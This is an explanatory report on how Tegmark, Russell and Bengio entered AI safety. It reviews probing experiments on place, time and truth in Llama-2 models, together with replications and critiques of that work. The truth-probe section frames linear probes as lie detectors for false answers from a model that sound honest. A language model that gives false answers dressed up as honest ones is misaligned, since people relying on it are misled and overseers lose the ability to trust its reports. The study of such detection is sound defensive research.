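# Established scientists entering AI safety: joining existing research agendas compared with founding new ones

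## Joining a research agenda or founding one: the two paths and how influence is measured

AI safety is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Some AI safety researchers have never worked on anything else, while others join after a full career in another field, such as physics, or in another part of AI, and bring a reputation, students and funding with them. This report calls the second group late-career entrants.

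A research agenda is a shared problem, a family of methods and a view of what counts as progress, on which several people can work. A late-career entrant joins an agenda by publishing work whose problem and methods other groups already use, and founds one by publishing a new problem statement or approach and asking others to work on it. This report measures the influence of each path by how much other people cite and repeat the research it leads to. Either path could plausibly have had more influence. A joiner has colleagues who can check a result soon after it appears, but may add little that those colleagues would not have found anyway. A founder may open up a new subject, or may publish a proposal that people admire but do not act on.

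### Tegmark, Russell and Bengio

The physicist Max Tegmark took his PhD at Berkeley in 1994, received tenure at the University of Pennsylvania in 2003 and moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in September 2004, according to his MIT faculty profile. For about twenty-five years he worked mainly on cosmology and quantum information. He now mainly studies what he calls the physics of intelligence, which uses techniques from physics to understand brains and AI systems.

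Tegmark is also a founder and the chair of the Future of Life Institute, according to its page *Our people*. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns and gives grants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its page *Our history* dates its founding to May 2014. Tegmark wrote about the dangers of AI before he published anything on how neural networks work. He posted a short paper on "friendly" AI as a challenge for physics in September 2014, and his papers on neural networks start in 2016, according to *Max Tegmark*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max* lists 37 publications from machine-learning venues between 2017 and 2025, counting workshop versions separately.

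Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI about two decades before he turned to AI's risks. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* introduced a wide readership to his proposal that machines should serve human goals while remaining uncertain what those goals are. He and his colleagues formalised this idea as the assistance game.

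Yoshua Bengio was already an AI researcher. He began research in 1986 and became a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind today's chatbots. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, according to the Journal of Democracy's *Yoshua Bengio*. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading Russell's book before publication and following the argument intellectually, but continuing his work as before because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten that estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern grew over the winter and spring of 2023, and he signed the open letter from Tegmark's institute calling for a pause on training runs larger than GPT-4's.

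Bengio also dates his new scientific direction to 2023, in *Introducing LawZero*. In March 2025 he stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the Montreal laboratory he co-founded, and on 3 June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit for safety research that had already raised nearly $30 million (Booth, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025).

### Telling joining from founding

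Whether a piece of work joins a research agenda or founds one depends on what existed before it appeared. There are three questions: did other people already recognise the problem, did they already use the method, and were researchers outside the authors' circle already working on it? If the answer to all three is yes, the work is joining. If neither the method nor the outside researchers were there, the work is founding, however old the problem, since hardly any problem in AI safety is wholly new. Other combinations need judgement.

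*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is a clear case of joining, because its problem, its method and an outside research community already existed. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for something like a map of the world inside language models that had processed only text. Bastien Liétard and colleagues had searched smaller models for the coordinates of cities in 2021, and Gurnee and Tegmark call their own method "the standard technique". Other groups had already recovered the state of the board from networks trained on Othello moves, and there was an established literature on interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside neural networks.

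*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is an example of founding an agenda. It proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The problem was old, and the paper credits earlier books by Nick Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark with the warning about superhuman agents. Whether the method was new is harder to judge, because philosophers had for years discussed AI that only answers questions, and the proposal builds on existing work in probabilistic deep learning. But the particular research plan was new, with its own training objective and account of how to stop goals from emerging, and no outside group was pursuing it. The abstract ends with the hope that researchers, developers and policymakers will come to favour this path, which in effect asks others to work on it.

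DafnyBench is harder to classify. Chloe Loughridge, Tegmark and eight co-authors posted this benchmark in June 2024 to measure how well language models can help prove that a computer program meets its specification. People had wanted such proofs for decades, benchmarks were a familiar tool, and software-verification researchers were already working on both, so the answer to all three questions is yes. Yet few of those researchers worked on AI safety, and Tegmark had his own reason for wanting machines that can write proofs, because he had argued that a safe AI system needs a proof. The benchmark could therefore be a contribution to somebody else's agenda or groundwork for his. Dates are easier to check than motives, and by date DafnyBench counts as joining an existing agenda. There is a reasonable case for counting it as founding, though, so any conclusion that depends on its classification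 should be treated with caution.

The test classifies papers rather than people because the same scientist can do both founding and joining work. *Provably safe systems*, which Tegmark and Steve Omohundro posted in September 2023, is clearly a founding paper. Its subtitle calls its approach the only path to controllable AGI (AI with general abilities at the human level). The next month Tegmark posted two pieces of joining work, the map experiments with Wes Gurnee and experiments with Samuel Marks on how language models represent true and false statements. Bengio's group is developing Scientist AI but has also published on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find inputs that make it misbehave, which other laboratories had taken up well before. Tegmark, Bengio and Russell are also among the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 paper that set out guaranteed safe AI, a family of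 proposals for AI systems that come with a proof of safety. David Dalrymple is first author on that paper and Gurnee is first author on the map paper, so on both paths a good part of the credit belongs to people other than the famous entrant.

Some of the most visible work by these scientists neither joins an existing agenda nor founds a new one. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts summarises for governments what researchers already know about the capabilities and risks of AI. The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025, which all three men co-authored, does something similar for research priorities. Such documents can matter a great deal to policy, but they synthesise work from many agendas rather than adding results to one or starting another. This comparison leaves them out because including them would mostly raise Bengio's totals without showing which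 path works better.

### Activations and linear probes

Much of the work by scientists who joined existing agendas relies on one simple tool for interpreting a neural network's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as they turn an input into an output. In the Llama-2 language models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, each token (a word or a piece of one) has between 4,096 and 8,192 of these numbers at every layer, depending on the size of the model, and nobody can tell what they stand for just by looking at them.

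A linear probe is a way to find out whether the activations carry some particular piece of information. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model had only two activations per city name. For Oslo they are 2.5 and 1.0, for Rome 1.6 and 1.0, for Cairo 0.5 and 2.0. The true latitudes are about 60, 42 and 30 degrees north. Fitting a probe means finding one weight for each activation so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the latitude. Here the weights 20 and 10 do it exactly:

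- Oslo: 20 × 2.5 + 10 × 1.0 = 60
- Rome: 20 × 1.6 + 10 × 1.0 = 42
- Cairo: 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 2.0 = 30

The important test uses a city that was not in the fitting data. If the activations for Madrid are 1.5 and 0.8, the probe predicts a latitude of 20 × 1.5 + 10 × 0.8 = 38 degrees. The true figure is about 40. Similarly small errors across thousands of unseen places would be good evidence that a simple weighted sum of the activations can recover latitude.

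With thousands of weights in place of two, a probe can fit its training examples by memorising them. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore use ridge regression, which charges a price for large weights. If A is the table of activations, Y the true coordinates and W the weights, the procedure picks the W that makes

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the prediction error and the second is the penalty, whose strength λ the researcher tunes on the training data. In the toy example, λ = 1 would pull the weights from 20 and 10 to roughly 18 and 10 and put Oslo at 55 degrees. That is a pure loss with two clean activations. With several thousand noisy ones the penalty usually pays for itself on new examples.

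Gurnee and Tegmark trace the technique to Bengio's laboratory. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), seven years before Bengio turned to safety, Alain and Bengio fitted probes to image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers, which can take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. On ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input picked the wrong category 99% of the time, while a probe on the last block of layers did so only 31% of the time. The network makes the information in the image easier for a simple classifier to use, without adding any.

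Two cautions apply whenever someone tries to repeat a probing result. First, a successful probe doesn't prove that the network learned anything. Alain and Bengio found that even an untrained network, with random weights, could cut a probe's error at recognising handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Second, activations can contain information that has no effect on the output. Gurnee and Tegmark warn of this themselves. A probe that predicts latitude well shows that latitude can be read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

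### Three measures of influence

Citations are the easiest measure of influence to collect, but a count does not show why anyone cited the paper. Refutations and polite mentions in introductions all add to it. Counts also grow with the age of the paper and the size of the field, which favours a 2023 paper in a crowded area like interpretability over a 2025 proposal that nobody else works on yet. Fame distorts them further. Booth describes Bengio as the world's most-cited computer scientist, so a paper with his name on it starts with readers an unknown author would have to attract. Citations to Tegmark's papers also leave out whatever he achieved through the Future of Life Institute, which says it ran grant programmes for AI safety in 2015 and 2018.

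Replication, an independent repeat of a result, gives better evidence of whether the result is true. The map experiments can illustrate its three kinds. In a direct replication, another group refits the probes using the same place names and models and checks whether the numbers match, which mainly catches mistakes. This takes little work here because Gurnee and Tegmark released their data and code. An extended replication tries new models or new data, perhaps a different family of language models or a list of villages, to see how far the finding reaches. A controlled replication tests a rival explanation. One could fit the same probes to an untrained network, and if they did just as well, the map would not be a result of learning. *More than Correlation*, a follow-up from December 2023, also belongs in this category because it examines whether the map plays a causal part in what the model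 does or is readable but unused.

Replication is a biased way to compare the two paths because experiments are easier to replicate than new research programmes. Another laboratory can check an experimental result within weeks, but a research programme has no result to repeat until someone builds part of it. The nearest equivalent is for an outside group to check a proof or try out a component. A founding paper with no replications may have failed, or its programme may still be at an early stage.

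The last measure, use by other groups, comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by influence. For joining work, it means that others adopt the data, code or method. Researchers have applied linear probes, for example, to document ranking, to the study of hallucinations and, in *LPASS* (2025), to finding security flaws in software. For a founded agenda, it means that people independent of the founder start to work on the problem. Use is also the hardest measure to count, because companies often don't publish what they do with a method internally, and a founder with money can pay for activity that looks like adoption. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of a new mathematical paper on Scientist AI, showed that the agenda was still active seventeen months after the first proposal. But Bengio led the team that wrote the paper, so it is not evidence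 of use by anyone else.

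## Experiments on place and time in language models, and attempts to repeat them

Gurnee and Tegmark posted their map experiments in October 2023 and published a revised version in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested whether the models had learned a map and a timeline, or only a great many separate associations between words.

### Six datasets and three models

They built six lists of names, each name paired with a location or a date. The world and US places came mostly from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and the New York places from the city's open data. They dropped any place from the world list whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, since a model may have learned nothing about such an obscure place. The other three lists covered historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books from 1950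 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and saved the activations at the last token of the name. The last token matters because these models process text from left to right, so the activations at "New" cannot depend on whether "York" or "Zealand" follows. They fitted a linear probe at each layer and tested it on names not used in the fitting. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

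These are the scores at a layer 60% of the way through each model:

| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
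| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Larger models scored higher on every list. Within each model, scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Scores were lowest for New York, which Gurnee and Tegmark had expected because the list is full of schools, bridges and housing projects that few people write about. But the 70-billion-parameter model's proportional gain over the smaller models was larger here than on any other list, and they took this as a hint that still larger models could form detailed maps of single cities. Its R² for New York was still only 0.36, which leaves nearly two thirds of the variation unexplained.

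### Checks on the probes

Gurnee and Tegmark tried a small neural network with 256 hidden units as a probe, because it can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses. It raised R² from 0.911 to 0.926 on world places with the largest model, and lowered it from 0.359 to 0.312 on New York. A weighted sum could therefore recover almost all the location information that either probe could find. Adding relevant words to the prompt, such as a request for the place's latitude and longitude before its name, barely changed the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them by more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected.

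A more serious worry is that the probe might supply the geography itself. Suppose the activations contain only a marker for each country. The probe could give the marker for France a weight equal to France's latitude, do the same for every other country, and put each city at the centre of its country. The result would look like a world map, although nothing in the model related France to Spain.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe without one country's data, used it to predict where that country's cities were, and repeated this for each country. They scored each prediction by the fraction of other predictions that were closer to the place's true location, so lower is better and random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from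 guessing. Leaving out a century of historical figures hardly changed it, from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the models contain real geometry, and conceded that markers for regions that cut across country borders could produce the same pattern.

Leaving out a whole type of name tests whether cities and landmarks share one latitude direction or each have their own. The error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, which suggests that they mostly share one. The error for songs, films and books rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271.

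These results don't show that the model uses the information, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found some that respond to location or date across every type of name in the lists. The published version adds interventions on such neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model. In one, they fixed a "time neuron" at a series of values while the model predicted the release decade of a famous song, a famous film and a famous book. Changing the value could change the prediction for all three. They used nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

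They also switched off two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions on a set of Wikipedia articles worsened most. With one space neuron off, the worst cases were mostly climate classifications and temperatures. With the other off, five of the ten worst cases were the word "Europe", as in a phrase describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The model's loss on that word rose by 1.97. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the right word about a seventh of its earlier probability. Because these are only the ten most affected passages for each neuron, they show that the neurons can matter but give little evidence of how often they do.

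### The world-model claim

The first version of the paper concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The published version makes the much weaker claim that they have the "basic ingredients of a world model". A literal world model should support new inferences, such as the distance between two cities that no text mentions together, but a network could contain the ingredients and never combine them.

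The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized the first wording soon after the paper appeared. He largely accepted the results but objected that a correlation is not a causal model. People mention Dallas and Austin in the same sentences about Texas, so word use will track location whether or not anything in the network works as a map. He also pointed out that the paper's own figure puts dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed asking the model how far one of those misplaced cities is from a correctly placed one, to see whether the answer matches the wrong position. Davis strongly expected that it would not, and took that as evidence that the model does not use the map. He also noted that the paper treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, without joining the two ends.

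The complaint about longitude applies to the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted it to predict longitude as a number on a line, so it could not have produced a circle whatever the activations contained. The probe may also have placed cities in the ocean partly because it was too simple. Davis's test is a harder objection to answer. Gurnee and Tegmark report that in preliminary experiments their models struggled with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations unless they reasoned in several steps, which if anything supports Davis's objection.

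The interventions address part of the objection by showing that at least one neuron aligned with the time direction influences which date the model gives. The date information is therefore more than a by-product that only a probe can find. The interventions don't show that the model calculates anything with coordinates. They also don't show that it has a model of causes in the world, which Marcus was asking for, since a neuron can cause an output in a network without one.

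Marcus also complained, with some justification, that the finding was not new. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan had shown in 2009 that language encodes geographical information, and Michal Konkol and colleagues had tested word vectors for geography in 2017. Gurnee and Tegmark name Konkol's study and a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues as the closest to their own. Liétard's group had called the geographic information in small language models "limited" but had found more in larger ones. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their result as confirming this with 100 times the parameters and ten times the labelled data. Their paper was therefore a larger and more careful version of existing work, and many researchers already had the tools to check it.

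### Repeating the experiment without a language model

The most informative check comes from *World Properties without World Models*, by the psychologist Elan Barenholtz (2026). It used the original data for world places and historical figures, with the same split between fitting and test names. In a direct replication, new probes on Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.87 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death, against the published 0.88 and 0.79. In an extended replication, probes on Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model from another family, reached 0.74 and 0.70.

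As a control, Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it. These embeddings don't process context, so any geography they contain must come from word statistics. Barenholtz averaged the vectors for the words in each name. With GloVe embeddings, the probe scored 0.47 on latitude, 0.53 on longitude and 0.50 on year of death, so about half the variation in place and time is available without a language model. The positions of the vectors also suggest where the geographic information comes from. Names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "organising", names of western places to American universities, and names of southern places to words like "dengue".

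Averaging word vectors is a crude way to represent a place, because an average cannot tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each subject with a Wikipedia article. This closed most of the remaining gap. On the test names that have such a vector, the results were:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
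|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per subject | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The comparison somewhat favors Wikipedia2Vec. Its vectors are already matched to the right subjects, while a language model has to work out the subject from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the place names. Wikipedia2Vec and Pythia have nearly the same R² on places, but Pythia's typical distance error is half as large, an advantage that R² alone doesn't show.

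Barenholtz then examined Llama's lead over the word vectors, most of which comes from placing names in the right country or century. A predictor given only a place's country, and always answering with that country's average coordinates, would score 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude, better than any model tested. For historical figures, the century alone gives an R² of practically 1. A model can therefore score very high without any information about where places lie within their countries. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, though this was well above GloVe's 0.06.

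In an analysis more favorable to the language model, Barenholtz removed from Llama's activations everything that a country label could predict and fitted a new probe to the remainder. This probe could no longer locate places on Earth, but it ordered places within their countries better than before, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude. The correlation fell only to 0.46 when Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could explain. Llama-2-7B therefore seems to contain some local geography beyond country labels and simple word associations.

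The result least favourable to a world map came from leaving whole continents out of the probe's training data. Every representation did worse than a constant guess at the average, with R² for Llama at −0.22 on latitude and −0.64 on longitude. This test is harsher than leaving out one country, since a missing country still has neighbours in the data. But if the probe had found a global coordinate system, one would expect it to place an unseen continent at least roughly. Results for time were a little better. With whole periods left out, R² was 0.19 for Llama and −0.11 for GloVe.

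The control also has weaknesses. In an early version of the paper, which used only 100 cities, removing the directions spanned by country names lowered GloVe's R² on latitude by 0.41. On the 33,500 places in the original dataset that have a GloVe vector, the same operation lowered it by less than 0.10, compared with 0.03 for matched random words, so the signal is much more spread out than the small sample suggested. Barenholtz also tested nothing larger than Llama-2-7B, so the comparison does not yet cover the 70-billion-parameter model that produced the original paper's best maps. Barenholtz concludes only that accurate decoding cannot show that language models have world models, not that they lack them.

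### Why word statistics contain a map

It is still odd that a plain weighted sum should be enough to turn word statistics into latitudes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let P_i be the frequency of word i in a large body of text, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. Static word embeddings approximately compress a large table with the entries

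M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry is 0 if two words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and 1.2 if they occur together four times as often.

The main assumption is that, for words that name points in time or space, these entries depend only on the distance between the points. The years 1910 and 1920 should then keep each other's company about as much as 1960 and 1970 do. Karkada and colleagues found that real text fits this well, and that for years the entries fade roughly exponentially as the gap grows. From there they prove that the vector for a year at position x on the timeline is a list of waves, that is, sines and cosines of k₁x, k₂x and so on. The height of the nth wave is

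a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

where σ sets how slowly the company of two years fades with distance. Because k_n is in the denominator, fast waves are small and slow waves dominate. The slowest wave rises across most of the timeline and so already puts the years in roughly the right order. A linear probe adds faster waves, suitably weighted, until the sum is close to a straight line, at which point it can give the year itself.

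The theory also predicts that, with r components, the squared error shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions. Halving the squared error takes twice as many components on a timeline and four times as many on a map, so a probe should need more components for places than for dates.

The formula for years assumes evenly spaced points, but cities and states are not evenly spaced. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues therefore computed the waves numerically. They found broad, slow patterns across the country that resemble those in word embeddings and in a language model's activations. They also deleted every entry that pairs two months from the table of English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "hurricane" are seasonal too. The same reasoning suggests that a model could place two cities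 correctly without having processed a sentence that mentions both. However, the proofs apply only to static embeddings. Similar geometry has been observed in larger models, but the theory does not yet cover how they use context to tell one meaning of a word from another.

### Tests on other data and other models

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied small scenes rather than geography. They gave a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion parameters sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of a spatial model, because the sentence contains the word "above" and the probe may only detect traces of that word.

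A better test is whether directions add up. If "above" and "right" are directions in the activations, their sum should match the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". When Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to a few main dimensions before comparing them, the mean cosine similarity was 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. In the full activations it was 0.40. Vectors are much more likely to point in similar directions by chance when there are only a few dimensions, so the first figure probably overstates how well the directions add up. Tehenan and colleagues also added these directions to the model's activations to steer what it wrote, and they take the results as evidence that the model uses them.

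Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used only the model's outputs. Companies such as Google and OpenAI sell access to models that turn a text into a single vector, but don't let customers see the activations. Feuerstein and colleagues took a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as very early and very late speeches, subtracted one vector from the other, and ranked all the remaining texts along the resulting line. They trained no probe, so there were no fitted weights that could memorise the data.

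Using two pairs of places and a Google model, they found that positions along the line correlated with true longitude at 0.94 and with latitude at 0.80. They also took the most-viewed populated places from the original world dataset and split them into three arcs of longitude. The order was more accurate from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan (a correlation of 0.93) than from Budapest to Tokyo (0.70). They suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle, which would be relevant to Davis's complaint. But they drew a separate line for each arc, and the three lines may not join into a circle. They also gave the model each city's country, as in "Manhattan, United States", and Barenholtz's results show how well the country alone can predict location.

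Feuerstein and colleagues' tests on time had the same kind of limit as Barenholtz's tests on continents. They could order days of newspaper coverage between May 2020 and October 2025 when the days fell between their chosen examples. A line drawn through news from one period did not extend reliably to later or earlier dates. They concluded that the line follows how topics changed over a particular period and is not a general axis of time.

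### Decoding and world models

Researchers have now established well that a weighted sum can decode coordinates and dates from language models. Barenholtz reproduced the numbers almost exactly, the result extends to another family of models, and Karkada and colleagues can explain much of it from first principles. Researchers disagree about whether to call what the probes find a world model, and the answer depends on two separate questions that are easy to confuse.

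One issue is where the structure comes from. Marcus treats an origin in word statistics as a reason to deny that there is a map, but a map learned from text can still be a map, if a poor one. The derivation by Karkada and colleagues makes his position harder to maintain, because it shows how word statistics can produce vectors whose arrangement reflects real distances.

There is less evidence about how the model uses this structure. Karkada and colleagues cite work in which language models appear to calculate with such geometry, for example to add months or to decide where to break a line of text. For places, the published interventions consist of switching off two neurons in the smallest Llama-2 model. Barenholtz recommends tests in which the facts conflict with word associations, such as a place whose described location differs from what its name suggests. Davis's question about distances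 would be a similar test. The present evidence makes "basic ingredients of a world model" a defensible description but does not support "literal world models".

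## Experiments on truth in language models, and attempts to repeat them

In the same month as the map experiments, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used linear probes to study whether a language model's activations separate true statements from false ones. If they do, a probe could serve as a lie detector and flag a false answer that sounds honest and that no person can check.

Other researchers already disagreed about this. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had given a language model true and false statements on several topics and trained a small neural network to tell them apart using the model's activations, which it did with high accuracy. Collin Burns and colleagues had built a linear probe for the same purpose without using true/false labels. Then Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment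 and tested the trained network on statements containing "not". The network's accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the network had learned something that merely correlates with truth in its training data. Word association is one candidate. "Beijing" and "China" often occur together, so a detector of close association would label both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true. Marks and Tegmark worked on this problem with a method that several groups were already using, so their paper clearly counts as joining an existing agenda.

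### Plain facts and their place in the model

They limited their study of truth to simple facts that their models, the Llama-2 family, had almost certainly learned. One dataset had statements about which countries cities are in, another had 354 statements about Spanish translations, and two more compared numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also wrote negated versions of the city and translation statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they used three messier collections from earlier papers, the largest with 31,960 statements.

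A probe might detect how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. The probability that Llama-2-70B gives a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for plain city statements and 0.95 for translations. When the statements are negated, the correlations become −0.63 and −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. A probe that classifies both plain and negated statements correctly therefore cannot be measuring probability alone.

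To find out which activations matter, Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt that ended by stating that Chicago is in Canada and asking for a label, TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced Chicago with Toronto, making the statement true, and ran the model again. They copied activations from the second run into the first, one layer and one token at a time, and recorded how far the label moved towards TRUE. Copying had a strong effect at the city's name and just before the label, as one would expect, but also on the last word and full stop of the statement. Marks and Tegmark took the activations at the end of the statement to represent whether the whole statement was true. The largest model showed the pattern for cities but not for translations.

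They then used principal component analysis to plot the activations at the full stop along the two directions in which they varied most. This technique uses no true/false labels, so it can't produce a split by fitting them. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements formed separate groups within each of the simple datasets. But in the 13-billion model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" was the opposite of the one for "smaller than", while in the 70-billion model the two pointed the same way. In the 7-billion model, the number statements grouped by surface features such as the word "eighty".

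### The difference-in-means probe

The probe that Marks and Tegmark recommend is very simple, and Kenneth Li and colleagues had already used a version of it to steer models. It takes the average activations of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe estimates the probability that a new statement is true as σ(θ·x), where x is the statement's activations minus the dataset average. The term θ·x is a weighted sum, as in any linear probe, and σ is the logistic function, which turns 0 into 50%, 4 into 98% and −4 into 2%.

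Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has two activations. The second is 2 for statements about Asian cities and −2 for all others. The first mixes truth with continent:

- True statements: (5, 2), (3, 2), (1, −2), (−1, −2), with average (2, 0)
- False statements: (1, 2), (−1, 2), (−3, −2), (−5, −2), with average (−2, 0)

So θ = (4, 0), and the score is four times the first activation. This classifies six of the eight statements correctly. It misclassifies the true statement at (−1, −2), which scores −4, and the false one at (1, 2), which scores 4, because the continent shifts their first activations in the wrong direction.

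The corrected probe uses σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance matrix. It records how much the activations vary, separately and together, among statements with the same truth value. In the example the variances are 5 and 4 and the covariance is 4, which gives

Σ = [5 4; 4 4],  Σ⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 1.25],  Σ⁻¹θ = (4, −4)

The new score is four times the first activation minus four times the second, which in effect subtracts the influence of the continent. Every true statement now scores 4 or 12, and every false one scores −4 or −12.

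Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear classifier, finds this corrected direction when the data are normally distributed and both classes have the same spread. The corrected direction is good for classifying statements but less suitable for changing what a model does. Adding the plain difference, (4, 0), to the average false statement gives exactly the average true statement. Moving along the corrected direction, (4, −4), would also change the second activation, and with it the continent. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the correction only to classify new statements from the same dataset, and the plain difference for everything else.

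### Transfer between datasets and interventions

A probe that detects truth should work on statements unlike those in its training data. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, whichever fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. Transfer was generally worse in the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as one would expect if the opposites cancel out features like word association. Probes trained on probable and improbable text that made no factual claims did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

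Marks and Tegmark used interventions to test whether the model uses these directions. The prompt contained two translations with correct labels and a third for the model to label. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured the change in the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE. They divided this change by the normal gap between true and false statements. An effect of 0 means the preference did not change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

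| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
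| Larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, the difference in means had a much larger effect than logistic regression throughout. In the larger model, the two methods were closer, and logistic regression had the larger effect in three of the eight comparisons. These effects are strong given that the directions were learned from cities and applied to Spanish vocabulary. They go well beyond the evidence from the map experiments, where the interventions affected a few individual neurons.

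The last row is a problem, though, because a direction learned from probable text containing no facts moved the 13-billion-parameter model's labels at least as much as the direction learned from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and suggest that it happened because truth and probability nearly coincide for translations. The same intervention on negated translations, where the two have a correlation of −0.89, would better distinguish the effect of truth from that of probability.

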